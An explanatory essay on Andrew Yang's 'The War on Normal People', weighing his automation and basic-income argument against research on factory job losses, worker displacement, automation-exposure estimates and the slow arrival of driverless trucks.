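# Andrew Yang's "The War on Normal People" (2018) and its argument about automation

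## The book and its argument

*The War on Normal People* is a book about automation by the American entrepreneur Andrew Yang. Yang argues that machines and software have already eliminated millions of factory jobs in the United States and will soon do the same in trucking, retail, food service and offices. He proposes that the federal government respond by paying $1,000 a month to every American aged 18 to 64. Hachette published the book on April 3, 2018, when Yang was a little-known candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, and it set out the ideas he was running on.

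### How Yang came to write it

Yang left corporate law after five months and later ran a test-preparation company. In 2011 he founded Venture for America, a nonprofit that places recent graduates in start-ups in cities such as Detroit, Cleveland and Baltimore, in the hope that the start-ups will grow and hire. He stepped down as its head in March 2017 and registered as a presidential candidate that November, but hardly anyone noticed. Yang recalls in *Starting the Campaign* that friends usually answered "Of what, your Co-op Board?" when he told them he was running for president.

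Yang's worry about jobs grew out of the limits of his nonprofit, Venture for America. By his count it helped create thousands of jobs, but start-ups hire the strongest applicants they can find, and most of their openings require a degree. In *Automation Is Not Tomorrow -- It's Today*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, Yang writes that this requirement alone rules out 68 percent of the population. Some of the start-ups also sold products that eliminated jobs elsewhere. In a March interview, Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he described six years of work in cities where many people had lost their place in the economy and not found another. When he took the problem to politicians, some told him they could not discuss it because any remedy big enough would make them sound extreme.

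Yang told MIT Technology Review (2018) that Donald Trump won the 2016 election because "we automated away 4 million manufacturing jobs" in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and other swing states. The book gives 4 million as the national total, so the link between lost jobs and swing votes is weaker than he made it sound.

Yang blames automation partly because of a news report. He recalls in the first chapter that automation had eliminated millions of factory jobs between 2000 and 2015, four times as many as globalization. CNNMoney (2017) carried a similar claim from two professors at Ball State University, who attributed 87 percent of factory job losses from 2000 to 2010 to more efficient factories and 13 percent to trade. Economists dispute such figures. *Trade vs. Productivity* (2017), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, attributes more than two-thirds of the losses in the same decade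 to trade pressure and weak American competitiveness.

Yang took his remedy, a basic income, from Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* and then *Raising the Floor* by the former union leader Andy Stern. In 2017 Stern told Yang that no presidential candidate supported a basic income, and Yang decided to run on one himself.

### Whom Yang calls normal

The phrase "normal people" in the title comes from a breakfast conversation in San Francisco. An operations manager at a large technology company told Yang that he had just helped set up a factory with 70 percent fewer workers than it would have had a few years earlier, and that most of its workers were technicians on laptops. He said he had "no idea what normal people are going to do".

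Yang uses "normal" in the statistical sense, to mean the American in the middle of the population by education, pay or savings. That person has neither a bachelor's degree nor a two-year associate's degree. The other figures come from extracts of the book in Eliason's published reading notes, also titled *The War on Normal People*. The median wage was $17.40 an hour, and the median personal income in 2016 was $31,099. Yang prefers the median to the mean, which was $46,550, because a small number of very high earners pull the mean up. The normal American has a net worth of about $36,000, but only about $6,000 of that is outside the home and the car, and ready savings are less than $500.

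Yang expects these numbers to surprise his readers, most of whom went to college and mix with others who did. About a third of Americans have a degree, so he calculates that if people picked friends at random, the chance that someone's five best friends were all graduates would be 0.36 percent.

The portrait is a composite, since a person with the median income need not have the median savings. The savings figure still matters to the argument, because someone with $500 cannot get through a long job search or move to another state on the chance of work there.

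The book has 22 chapters, which Open Library lists under three parts. "What's Happening to Jobs" covers recent economic history, the most common occupations and Yang's replies to objections. "What's Happening to Us" describes the consequences, which include falling marriage rates, people living on disability benefits, young men at home playing video games, and graduates crowding into a few cities while places like Youngstown, Ohio, empty out. "Solutions and Human Capitalism" contains his proposals. Human capitalism is Yang's name for an economy that a government judges by how people fare instead of by output alone.

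Yang calls the movement of millions of Americans out of work the Great Displacement. His account of its causes is broader than his campaign slogans. Baisier, in *Review of The War on Normal People* (2017), lists four causes that Yang identifies: technology, the growth of finance, changing corporate norms and globalization. Yang treats technology as the main one.

### The argument in five premises

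Put in order, Yang's case runs as follows.

1. Automation has already removed millions of American factory jobs.
2. Many of the workers who lost those jobs dropped out of the labor force for good, and the towns they lived in declined.
3. The most common jobs that remain are next.
4. Neither markets nor retraining will absorb the people who lose them.
5. The federal government must therefore separate income from work.

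Each of these needs a different kind of evidence, and much of the disagreement about the book comes from people using the wrong kind.

Nobody doubts that factories lost jobs, but the cause is in question. Much of the case for automation rests on figures for productivity, or output per worker, which do not directly measure the jobs lost to automation. According to Fortune (2016), the Ball State researchers calculated that the country would have needed 20.9 million workers to make the goods of 2010 at the productivity of 2000. Factories actually employed 12.1 million, so rising productivity saved the labor of 8.8 million workers.

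Automation is only one of the things that raise productivity. Suppose one plant makes 1,000 chairs a year with 100 workers, another makes 500 with 100 workers, and cheap imports close the second. Average output per worker rises from 7.5 chairs to 10, although neither plant has automated. J. Bradford Jensen, an economist at Georgetown University who thinks technical change did more damage than trade, told CNNMoney that some of that change was automation and some was design. To show that automation removed the jobs, a researcher has to compare plants or regions that adopted machines with similar ones that did not, and then make the same comparison for imports.

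A reader who blames China for the factory closures can still accept everything Yang reports about what happened to workers afterward. Judging whether they recovered requires evidence that follows people and towns over time. The unemployment rate is a poor guide because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose a factory lays off 100 people, and a few years later 60 have jobs, 10 are looking and 30 have given up. Their unemployment rate is 10 out of 70, or about 14 percent, though 40 of the 100 have no work.

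Yang therefore prefers the labor force participation rate, the share of a population that is working or looking for work. When he wrote, it was 62.9 percent, about the same as El Salvador's, while headline unemployment was 4.2 percent. He also cites a record 95 million "working-age" Americans outside the labor force, up from 70 million in 2000. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it includes students and retirees, as Yang concedes, and an aging country will have more retirees with or without automation. He puts the number who want a job now at 5 million. The prime-age rate, which covers people aged 25 to 54, is a fairer test because it excludes most students and retirees. Yang does use a prime-age figure in a later chapter, reporting that one in six men in that age range is either unemployed or out of the labor force.

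Yang also forecasts losses among the jobs that remain, mostly using figures that measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do. He cites a December 2016 White House report that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would be "subject to automation or replacement", and a Federal Reserve classification of 44 percent of all jobs as routine. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people will be out of work. Before exposure leads to layoffs, the technology has to work outside the laboratory and cost less than the worker, the law has to permit it, and customers have to accept it. Yang acknowledges such obstacles in a chapter on white-collar work that he posted on his campaign site, where he predicts that licensing rules and a strong doctors' lobby will hold back automation in medicine long after the software is good enough. Elsewhere he is less careful, and presents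 the White House's estimate for drivers as the government being "confident" that they will lose their jobs. A forecast of job loss has to name an occupation, a number and a date, and even then only later employment counts can show whether it was right.

### Why firms automate, and why Yang would let them

Yang argues that competition turns exposure to automation into job loss, because customers pay a company to get a task done and don't care how many people it employs. In his Quillette review, *The War on Normal People*, Uri Harris explains the next step most clearly, which is that once one competitor automates, the others must follow.

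Suppose, for example, that two firms answer telephone calls for airlines. Each spends $5 a call, nearly all of it on wages, and charges $5.50. One buys software that reduces its cost to $2 a call, then cuts its price to $4. The other would lose $1 a call if it matched that price with human staff. Even if its owner is fond of the staff and dislikes replacing them, the owner must buy the software or lose the contracts, and the staff would also lose their jobs if the firm lost its contracts.

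Yang encountered plenty of regret among individual managers, but it changes very little. An executive whose company replaces call center workers with software told him it was impossible to avoid "a lost generation of workers", and the conversation then moved to more pleasant topics. A Boston investor estimated that 70 percent of the start-ups he saw would destroy jobs. He felt "a little uneasy" about backing them but considered them good opportunities. Both speakers are unnamed friends who make or fund such products, so they have every reason to believe the products will work. Their comments are decent evidence of what the industry was trying to do in 2018, but much weaker evidence of what it would achieve. The remarks also explain the "war" in the title, in which Yang sees no malice. The people eliminating jobs are mostly doing what their customers and investors pay them to do.

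Noah Millman, in The Week's *Andrew Yang is the most radical 2020 candidate*, notes that Yang expects most of the job losses to come in recessions, when managers stop thinking about growth and look for costs to cut. The timing matters to Yang's argument because rapid automation should show up as rapid productivity growth. According to Miessler's *Summary*, Yang makes the testable prediction that this growth will appear in the next recession, when companies lay people off and replace them with machines.

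Yang calls himself "the farthest thing from a Luddite", a reference to the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and does not call for limits on automation. His reasons are mostly practical. Automated trucks should crash less often than tired drivers do, and software makes many services cheaper and more consistent. Baisier highlights the example of Ellie, an AI therapist for soldiers with post-traumatic stress. Many of the patients would rather confide in Ellie than in a human. Millman adds that the work machines do best is often the dullest and most dangerous work people have. Yang also does not want to hold inventors responsible for what follows. He told Carnegie Council that they are focused on making their inventions work, and that dealing with the downstream effects is the government's job.

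### From lost jobs to a basic income

The competition argument explains why each firm sheds workers. It doesn't show that the country ends up with fewer jobs, because customers who pay less for one thing have more to spend on another, and workers can move to tasks the machine does not do. The economist Daron Acemoglu gave CNNMoney the standard example of the cash machine, which took over handing out banknotes while bank tellers moved on to other work, with little sign of a collapse in bank employment.

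Yang does not deny that new jobs will appear. He says the real test is whether millions of them will be available to middle-aged people with little education, near where they already live. This question is better than the usual one about total national employment, but harder to answer. In national statistics, a hundred new engineering jobs in Seattle offset a hundred lost cashier jobs in Ohio, even though they don't help the cashiers. Yang therefore needs evidence about particular workers in particular places, since good national employment figures can neither prove nor disprove his premise.

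Yang is harsher on retraining. He would fund it, along with apprenticeships and help with moving, but he thinks it will fail for millions of people, and he told Carnegie Council that government programs were "essentially entirely ineffective". He mentioned one study in which the success rate was about 37 percent, and correctly pointed out that some of the participants who succeeded might have found work without the course. Determining whether a program is useful requires a comparison with similar workers who did not retrain.

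The last premise of the argument concerns a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone in a population, with no test of income or work. People on disability benefits risk losing them if they take a job, which Yang says is why almost nobody leaves the rolls, whereas a UBI continues whether or not the recipient works. Yang's version, the Freedom Dividend, would pay $1,000 a month. He would fund it mainly with a value-added tax, a tax on consumption that governments collect at each stage of production and sale. He borrows from the writer Peter Frase the idea that work produces goods, provides income and gives people a purpose. A monthly check can replace only the income, and much of the book's final part is about purpose.

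Yang argues that the federal government should respond to mass displacement because most states must balance their budgets and charities are too small. That may be right, but it does not by itself justify a UBI, since public jobs or wage subsidies would also be federal responses. Choosing among these policies requires evidence on costs and on how people behave when they receive the money, plus a judgment about what a society owes to people whose labor nobody wants to buy.

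Yang's $1,000 basic income also has defenders who do not rely on his forecasts about automation. In *Book Review ∙ The War on Normal People*, Widerquist (2019), a political theorist who has written about basic income since the 1990s, is glad that Yang wants one immediately rather than when machines do all the work. He argues that forty years of growth have brought normal people neither higher pay nor shorter hours. Someone who agrees with that could support the payment while doubting every forecast in the book.

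## Factory jobs and the towns that lost them

Yang treats the loss of factory jobs as a preview of what will happen to truck drivers and cashiers. If machines have already put millions of Americans out of work, and most of those people never recovered, his warning about the next round of job losses is much easier to believe. In *Self-Driving Vehicles*, another excerpt from the book, Yang writes that the country still had 17.5 million manufacturing workers in 2000, and that this fell to less than 12 million before rising slightly from 2011. He counts more than 5 million lost jobs and blames automation for over 80 percent of them, or 4 million.

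Nobody disputes the number of factory jobs lost. Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center in Michigan, reports in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018) that factory employment was fairly stable in the 1990s and then dropped by 3.4 million, or 20 percent, between 2000 and 2007. This was before the Great Recession, and it was the first time that most of the lost factory jobs did not return once the economy was growing again. Houseman rejects Yang's explanation for the decline.

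### Where the 80 percent comes from

Yang's percentage probably comes from *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (Hicks and Devaraj, 2015), the Ball State report behind the news stories about productivity and trade. The numbers match only roughly. Hicks and Devaraj count 5.65 million lost jobs, and 88 percent of that is almost 5 million, while Yang claims 4 million.

People often confuse the calculation Fortune reported with another in the same report. The one Fortune reported estimates how many workers factories would have needed in 2010 if productivity had stayed at its 2000 level. The report's text gives 20.9 million, but its table gives 20.27 million, which is 8.17 million more than factories actually employed.

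That gap is much larger than the 5.65 million jobs that disappeared, so it can't be a count of jobs lost. Hicks and Devaraj acknowledge this and offer the number as an illustration. Without the rise in productivity, goods would have cost more and customers would have bought fewer of them, so factories would not have hired all those extra workers.

The 88 percent comes from the second calculation, which divides the actual losses among trade, productivity and domestic demand. Trade accounts for 13.4 percent and productivity for 87.8 percent, while growing demand offsets 1.2 percent. Hicks and Devaraj name automation and information technology as the chief reasons productivity rose, but they don't measure either one. A press story, *The long-term jobs killer is not China* (2016), nevertheless attributed all the losses except trade's 13 percent to "enhanced productivity because of automation",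 and PBS carried a similar account.

In a later column for Ball State's research center, *Automation Risk, Trade Risk, and Public Policy* (2019), Hicks still held that productivity directly caused most of the losses, but he attributed only some of the productivity growth to automation. He also credited better-educated workers, digital inventories that made plants leaner, and statistical checks that caught expensive mistakes early. He added that a significant share of the improvement came from factories responding to the threat of Chinese competition. When a plant buys a machine because a Chinese rival has undercut its prices, trade and automation jointly cause the job losses, which cannot be split into a percentage for each.

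### The trouble with output per worker

Houseman's most damaging objection concerns computers and electronics, the industry that accounts for nearly half of the 8.17 million. It employed about 1.8 million people in 2000 and 1.1 million in 2010. By Hicks and Devaraj's method, it would have needed 5 million workers to make its 2010 output at 2000 productivity. By that measure, productivity replaced 3.9 million workers in an industry that started the decade with fewer than half that many, a claim Houseman calls "absurd".

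The odd result arises because government statisticians count improvements in quality as extra output. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for a faster computer, 100 of the new machines enter the statistics as 115 of the old ones, even if the same people assemble them in the same way. Houseman thinks the agencies are right to adjust for quality. But the resulting growth in productivity has little to do with machines replacing workers, because computer and chip factories had automated many years earlier and production was moving to Asia.

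The computer industry is small, but its growth distorts the figures for all of manufacturing. From 1977 to 2016, factory employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private employment as a whole. In Houseman's accounting, faster productivity growth in factories makes up 85 percent of that difference. When she leaves out computers, the share falls to 39 percent, and even that productivity growth includes much besides automation.

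Cars pose a similar problem. Between 2000 and 2007 the number of vehicles built in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's measured output rose by about 3.5 percent a year. Vehicles were getting better, and manufacturers were moving some assembly and parts production abroad.

Furniture is a real case of imports raising average productivity. Houseman describes Thomas Holmes's study of factories that made wooden bedroom and dining room furniture, an industry that lost half its jobs between 1997 and 2007. Holmes looked into two very large surviving plants. One made furniture that customers assemble themselves and had mechanized the finishing. The other turned out to import all of its wooden furniture from China.

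The timing of the job losses also fits poorly with Yang's argument. Campbell (2017) points out that Hicks and Devaraj start their analysis in 2000, although productivity had been growing at least as fast before then. The same method applied to 1987 through 2000 implies that factory employment would have risen 60 percent without productivity growth. Yet factories kept most of their workers in those years. Something other than the pace of productivity growth must explain why employment collapsed after 2000.

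### Robots and Chinese imports

Comparing places gives better evidence than dividing up a national total. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets across the United States and found that places lost more factory jobs if more of their industry made the kinds of goods that China was beginning to export in bulk. According to Houseman, they attributed a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to the growth of Chinese imports.

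Later work by the same economists with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price put the losses from 1999 onward at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, including jobs outside factories. Hicks and Devaraj accept that estimate. Their own figure for trade is about 750,000 factory jobs, which rises to 1.6 million when they include jobs lost at other businesses because of factory closures. The Acemoglu estimate for the same years is 1.4 to 1.7 million. The two sides therefore mostly agree about the job losses from imports but disagree about the remaining losses, which Hicks and Devaraj attribute to productivity and Yang attributes to machines.

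Trade may explain some of the remainder too. Houseman cites Campbell's estimate that the strong dollar eliminated 1.5 million factory jobs between 1995 and 2008 by making American goods expensive abroad and foreign goods cheap at home. Another study attributes 13 percent of the decline between 1993 and 2011 to multinational companies that moved parts production overseas. These estimates overlap, so adding them would count some jobs twice.

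The best-known estimate of job losses from robots comes from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared places whose industries had adopted industrial robots at different rates. Miller (2017) reported in *Evidence that robots are winning the race for American jobs* that each additional robot per thousand workers put up to six people out of work and reduced wages by as much as 0.75 percent. Slashdot's *Is Andrew Yang Wrong About Robots Taking Our Jobs?*, which excerpts a Slate article, puts the total at 360,000 to 670,000 jobs lost since 1990. Even the higher number is only about a sixth of Yang's 4 million.

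Yang could fairly reply that a count of industrial robots misses other kinds of automation, such as software and computer-controlled cutting tools. He told Carnegie Council that most of the displacement in factories came from very large stationary machines, not "robots that walk and talk". But Houseman describes two broader studies, and neither supports the 4 million figure.

The first looked at investment in information technology from 1980 to 2009. Outside the computer industry, factories that invested heavily in this technology had somewhat faster productivity growth in the 1990s, but that advantage faded in the 2000s, when the jobs disappeared. Where productivity did rise quickly, output was falling. A factory that automates can cut its prices and should sell more, so falling output suggests that average productivity rose because imports had closed the labor-intensive plants.

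In the second study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared places with many routine manual jobs, the kind machines most easily take over, with places that had few. The first group did not lose employment overall, though people moved between occupations. Automation's effects on manufacturing were largest in the 1980s and much smaller by the 2000s, which is nearly the reverse of Yang's account of the factories. Outside manufacturing, the effects grew over time, which lends some support to his worry about offices and shops.

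### The argument with Krugman

The disagreement became a campaign issue on October 15, 2019, when Yang and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a Democratic debate about why factory jobs had disappeared. Warren, whose jobs plan cited Houseman, said "the principal reason has been bad trade policy", according to the Upjohn Institute. An Associated Press fact check supported Yang's position. Paul Krugman, the economist and New York Times columnist, then wrote that Warren was closer to the truth than the fact-checkers and that Yang was offering "an inadequate solution to an imaginary problem". His main evidence was that productivity had risen less than half as much from 2007 to 2018 as in the previous 11 years.

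Yang's *Yes, robots are stealing your jobs* (2019) responded by citing the study that attributes 88 percent of the losses to automation. The reply was weak for the reasons Houseman had already given. *Making Andrew Yang Smarter* (2019), from the Washington think tank CEPR, added that the trade deficit had grown from 3 percent of the economy to almost 6 percent while the jobs were disappearing, which made trade the more obvious explanation.

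Krugman's argument has a gap too. Productivity growth was slow after 2007, but much of the collapse in factory employment came earlier, in the period when he says productivity grew faster. He also uses productivity to measure automation, which Houseman warns against. The measure still supports his argument better than Yang's, because rapid productivity growth can have other causes, while slow growth is hard to reconcile with machines replacing people on a huge scale. His point therefore counts against Yang's claim that mass automation was already well underway in 2018, but it helps much less in explaining why factories closed in 2003.

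A better defense of Yang starts by conceding the point about trade. A job that moves to China can later go to a machine there, and if the factory returns to the United States, it will probably need fewer workers than it did when it left. Krugman doubted that new trade policy would bring back many good jobs. Hicks argues that the surge of Chinese imports was a one-time event, because no other economy with a billion people is waiting to start trading, whereas automation will continue. On this view, automation is a good reason not to expect the old jobs to return. But automation did not eliminate 4 million of them, and the factory losses are a weaker precedent for Yang's argument than he thinks.

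### What happened to the workers

Yang also claims that many of the 5 million people who lost factory jobs left the workforce. He first cites a 2012 government survey in which 41 percent of displaced factory workers were still unemployed or no longer looking for work.

The number is real. *Gear Technology* (2013), a trade magazine, reported that the other 59 percent had found new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2012) has a slightly worse result for people who had held the lost job for at least three years: 55.6 percent were working, 23.8 percent were looking for work and 20.6 percent had left the labor force. So just over half of those without jobs were still looking for one. The survey, conducted in January 2012, covered jobs lost at any time in the previous three years, so some people had been searching for only a few weeks.

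Comparing rounds of the survey gives a better idea of how temporary the damage was. In the aftermath of the recession, only 39 percent of displaced factory workers had new jobs (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2010). The share was 59 percent four years later (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2014) and 57 percent a decade after that (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Worker Displacement*, 2024). The table compares displaced factory workers with displaced workers in all industries, again counting only people who had held the lost job for at least three years.

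| Survey date | Displaced factory workers with a job | All displaced workers with a job |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 39% | 49% |
| January 2012 | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| January 2014 | 59.3% | 61.3% |
| January 2024 | 57.4% | 65.7% |

In the year Yang cites, displaced factory workers were about as likely to be working again as other displaced workers, and more likely than those who had lost jobs in retail and wholesale, half of whom were working. By 2024 they had fallen eight percentage points behind other displaced workers, which supports Yang better than the figure he used. The survey reaches few displaced factory workers, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a strong labor market had clearly not solved their problem.

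His second piece of evidence is much weaker. Yang writes that among 200,000 displaced factory workers in Indiana, 44 percent had no payroll record at all by 2014. The study behind this claim, the Indiana Business Research Center's *Where did they go?*, used state records to follow all 174,865 people who worked in transportation equipment and primary metals in 2001 and 2002, not only those who were displaced. Many never lost a job. In 2014, a third were still in the same two industries, and another 23 percent worked elsewhere in Indiana.

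The other 44 percent had no Indiana payroll record, but they were not necessarily out of work. Tim Slaper, who led the study, told Ropeik (2016), in *Key Indiana Manufacturing Sectors Saw Major Outflow Over A Decade*, that these people might have retired, left the state, died or become self-employed. Someone who was 55 in 2002 would have been 67 by 2014. A machinist who moved to Ohio for a better job would also be in this group.

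A third of the workers enrolled in state job assistance, though Yang says that few used government programs. Of those who enrolled, 57 percent later returned to manufacturing. This doesn't prove that the programs worked, since some would have returned anyway, but it hardly fits his picture of workers who got no help.

Better evidence of lasting harm comes from studies that compare people who lost jobs with similar people who kept theirs. Houseman describes two. In Pennsylvania, long-serving workers laid off by struggling firms suffered long-term losses averaging 25 percent of their previous earnings. A study of Social Security records found that workers caught in a mass layoff immediately lost 30 percent of their earnings and still earned 20 percent less than comparable workers 15 to 20 years later. The losses were worse for people laid off during a recession.

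These results support Yang's pessimism. But he concentrates on people who never work again, and much of the harm falls on those who find new jobs and earn less for the rest of their careers. Employment surveys count a displaced machinist who takes a warehouse job as employed, even if the job pays less.

### Disability, towns and families

Yang writes that many of those who found no job became destitute and applied for disability benefits. The disability rolls grew by 3.5 million after 2000, with large increases in states such as Ohio, Michigan and Pennsylvania. According to Yang, about half of the 310,000 Michigan residents who left the workforce between 2003 and 2013 went on disability. If he is right, the unemployment rate understates the damage.

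Factory closures could plausibly have pushed workers onto disability benefits, because a worker with a bad back may manage in a job he has held for 20 years and find that no other employer will take him. But the baby boomers were also reaching the ages at which disability is common, so the rolls would have grown even if every factory had stayed open. We cannot tell from the national increase how many recipients would still be working if their plants had survived.

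Yang's case about towns is stronger. Houseman cites an estimate that each manufacturing job in a city supports 1.6 jobs outside manufacturing, because factory workers spend their wages at local businesses. When a large plant closes, restaurants and shops lose customers just as the plant's workers start looking for jobs there. She writes that local economies usually recover from small losses, but that a large one can depress a region for decades. A study of Brazil's tariff cuts in the early 1990s found that regions facing larger cuts had long declines in formal employment and earnings compared with other regions, and that the gap grew over time. Workers did not move away quickly, and new firms did not move in quickly, although economists often assume that one or the other will happen.

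Youngstown, Ohio, Yang's example of a town that never recovered, fits this pattern of lasting decline but fits his explanation less well. Its steel mills began closing in 1977, more than two decades before the losses in his statistics. Houseman blames the steel industry's decline in that period on weak demand after the oil price rises and on new mills in developing countries. Technology mattered too. *The long-term jobs killer is not China* describes research on minimills, a newer and more efficient kind of steel plant. American steelmaking lost 75 percent of its workforce between 1962 and 2005 without shipping less steel, and the minimill had a strong effect even after the researchers accounted for trade. Steel may be the best example of what Yang says happened to factories in general.

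Yang's argument is less certain when it turns to families and health. He writes that 40 percent of American children are born outside marriage, largely because working-class adults marry less, and that overdoses and suicides now kill more people than car accidents. He also describes jobless young men who spend their days playing video games. Losing a job can damage a marriage or a person's health, but marriage was declining long before 2000, and the surge in the supply of opioids would have killed many people even in a booming economy. It is also hard to tell whether young men play video games because they have no job or turn down dull jobs because the games have become so good.

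### The workforce since 2018

Yang's figure of 5 million people outside the workforce who wanted a job is a far better measure of the damage than his total of 95 million people outside the workforce. The smaller figure has changed little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 5.8 million such people in January 2026, and only 475,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

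The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job fell from 80.6 percent in January 2020 to 69.6 percent that April, then rose to 80.9 percent by January 2026, according to The Dangerous Economist (2026), a blog that follows the official data. It had been that high in only five other months since April 2001. If automation was pushing a growing share of Americans out of work, the effect had not appeared in this figure eight years after the book. The average covers men and women nationwide, though, so it could hide a decline among men in former factory towns.

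Job losses among long-serving factory workers have risen recently. Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors* reports that 642,000 of them lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025, up from 427,000 between 2021 and 2023. Plant Services' *Manufacturing breaks job-loss streak, adds 5,000 jobs in January* reports that factories added 5,000 jobs in January 2026 after 13 months of decline. Across all industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) found that about the same share of these workers were back at work as two years earlier. But among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, only 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the 2024 survey.

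## The forecast for trucking, retail, call centers and offices

Yang expects the next job losses in the country's five most common kinds of work. *Andrew Yang and the Normies*, a critical review of the book in the Washington Free Beacon, lists the number of people in each: office and administrative support (22 million), retail (14.5 million), food preparation (12.9 million), trucking (9.7 million) and factory production (9.1 million). The trucking figure must cover transportation as a whole, since Yang counts only 3.5 million truck drivers. The five groups total about 68 million people, roughly half of American workers. If automation eliminated a fifth of their jobs, nearly 14 million would be lost, more than twice the number of factory jobs lost after 2000.

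### What the exposure studies measured

The best-known estimate in this debate comes from the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, who concluded in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations that computers could potentially take over, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labeled each one automatable or not. They called a job automatable only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of it.

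They then trained a statistical model on those labels and on government database scores for nine features of each job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated, and Frey and Osborne called anything above 70 percent high risk. The 47 percent is the share of workers in those high-risk occupations, not a worker's chance of losing a job or the share of jobs that will disappear.

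When Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of the labeled occupations, it predicted the labels of the other half well. But this shows only that the researchers had labeled jobs consistently. If they were wrong about what machines could do, the model would reproduce their mistake. Its estimates also differed from some of their labels. American Action Forum, a policy institute, points out that they had considered restaurant servers safe, while the model gave servers a 94 percent chance of automation. They had labeled surveyors automatable, but the model put the chance at 38 percent.

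Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out future wages, the price of the machines, regulation and public resistance.

Yang's other main figure, that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour are vulnerable, is based on the same study. The White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) ranked occupations by pay and applied Frey and Osborne's scores to them. It calculated that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour "would come under pressure", compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. The 47 percent and 83 percent figures are therefore not independent evidence. The report also included a much lower estimate from researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They examined the tasks within each job and estimated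 that only 9 percent of jobs were at risk of disappearing, because few jobs consist entirely of tasks a machine can do.

Yang turned estimates of exposure to automation into predictions, most clearly for drivers. The White House economists estimated that self-driving vehicles could leave 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs "threatened or substantially altered". They did not subtract any new jobs, and warned that the change might take decades. Yang writes that the technology will eliminate those jobs in 10 to 15 years. Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) had dropped the qualifications before him, turning an earlier release of the 83 percent figure into an 83 percent chance that robots would take low-wage workers' jobs.

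### The economics of driverless trucks

Yang's most specific forecast is for trucking, which he expects to change in stages. At first, a computer does much of the driving while a human stays in the cab as a backup. Because that person can rest on the way, the truck can run for more than the 11 hours a day that drivers now work, and Yang expects drivers' pay to fall. Trucks then travel in convoys, with a human driving the lead truck and the others following automatically, which reduces wind resistance and saves fuel. Drivers get in at docking stations outside cities and take the trucks the last 10 miles. As highway trucks stop needing anyone on board, the industry needs far fewer drivers. Yang writes that the best estimates put all this between 2020 and 2030.

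The incentive to automate freight is financial. Yang cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that it would save $168 billion a year: $35 billion in fuel, $70 billion in labor, $36 billion from fewer accidents and $27 billion from using trucks and equipment more fully. He adds that this would be enough to pay the drivers their $40,000 salaries to stay home and still save almost $100 billion. He seems to have subtracted the $70 billion in labor savings from the total, which leaves $98 billion.

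But $70 billion would pay only 1.75 million people at $40,000 each, half the number of drivers he counts. Paying all 3.5 million would cost $140 billion and leave $28 billion. Either the savings are much smaller than he thinks or fewer drivers are at risk.

The second is more likely. Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, reports that a broad government category that includes "driver/sales workers" as well as truckers had roughly 3.5 million workers in 2022. Drivers of heavy trucks numbered almost 2 million. Of these, Salman, a finance researcher drawing on work by Viscelli and by Gittleman and Monaco, considers long-distance drivers with few specialized tasks most at risk. Developers of self-driving trucks are concentrating on highways, and someone who hauls full loads between depots does little except drive. A driver who delivers beer to restaurants also has to unload it and deal with the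 customers. For this reason, the White House economists estimated that only 20 to 60 percent of light-truck and delivery jobs were at risk.

Yang is probably also too pessimistic about the roadside economy. He writes that up to 5.2 million people serve truckers at truck stops, diners and motels, and assumes each trucker spends $5,000 a year on the road, or $17.5 billion in all. That comes to less than $3,400 a year for each worker, so most of them must earn their living mainly from other customers. A small town beside a highway could still lose most of its business.

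Driverless vehicles have spread more slowly than Yang forecast. He reported that companies expected mass adoption to begin in 2020, and that a senior official at a ride-sharing company expected driverless cars to provide half its rides by 2022. In 2022 Waymo, the first company to offer the public driverless rides, was operating in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco. Driverless trucks were still not in widespread use when Salman wrote in November 2025. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from 1.68 million in 2015, by the White House economists' count, to almost 2 million in 2022. Yang's forecast runs to 2030, but nearly all of the displacement he predicted would have to happen in the last few years of that period.

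### Drivers who leave early

Salman's main finding is that the threat of automation can shrink an occupation before any machine takes over its work. He used driver's license records from California and New York and maps of Waymo's service areas between 2017 and 2024. In California, the share of drivers with a commercial license fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point in zip codes where Waymo began operating, relative to other zip codes in the same county.

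Waymo might have chosen places where trucking was already declining, so Salman also looked at New York State, where the company offered no service. He used Facebook data to measure how many friends people in each New York zip code had in the areas with driverless cars. Commercial licenses declined more where those ties were stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in these ties went with a 9 percent lower share of commercial drivers, and the effect was larger among young people. He found no similar effect for local delivery or bus drivers, or for friendships with people in cities that had no large-scale testing. This makes it more likely that people were reacting to what they had heard about driverless vehicles.

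Salman calculates that an increase of that size across the country would mean about 180,000 fewer drivers. This is an extrapolation, and exposed places can lose drivers relative to others even while the total number of drivers grows. Drivers who stayed worked longer hours and took out fewer mortgages. Exposed households also spent more on alcohol and tobacco, which Salman interprets as a sign of anxiety.

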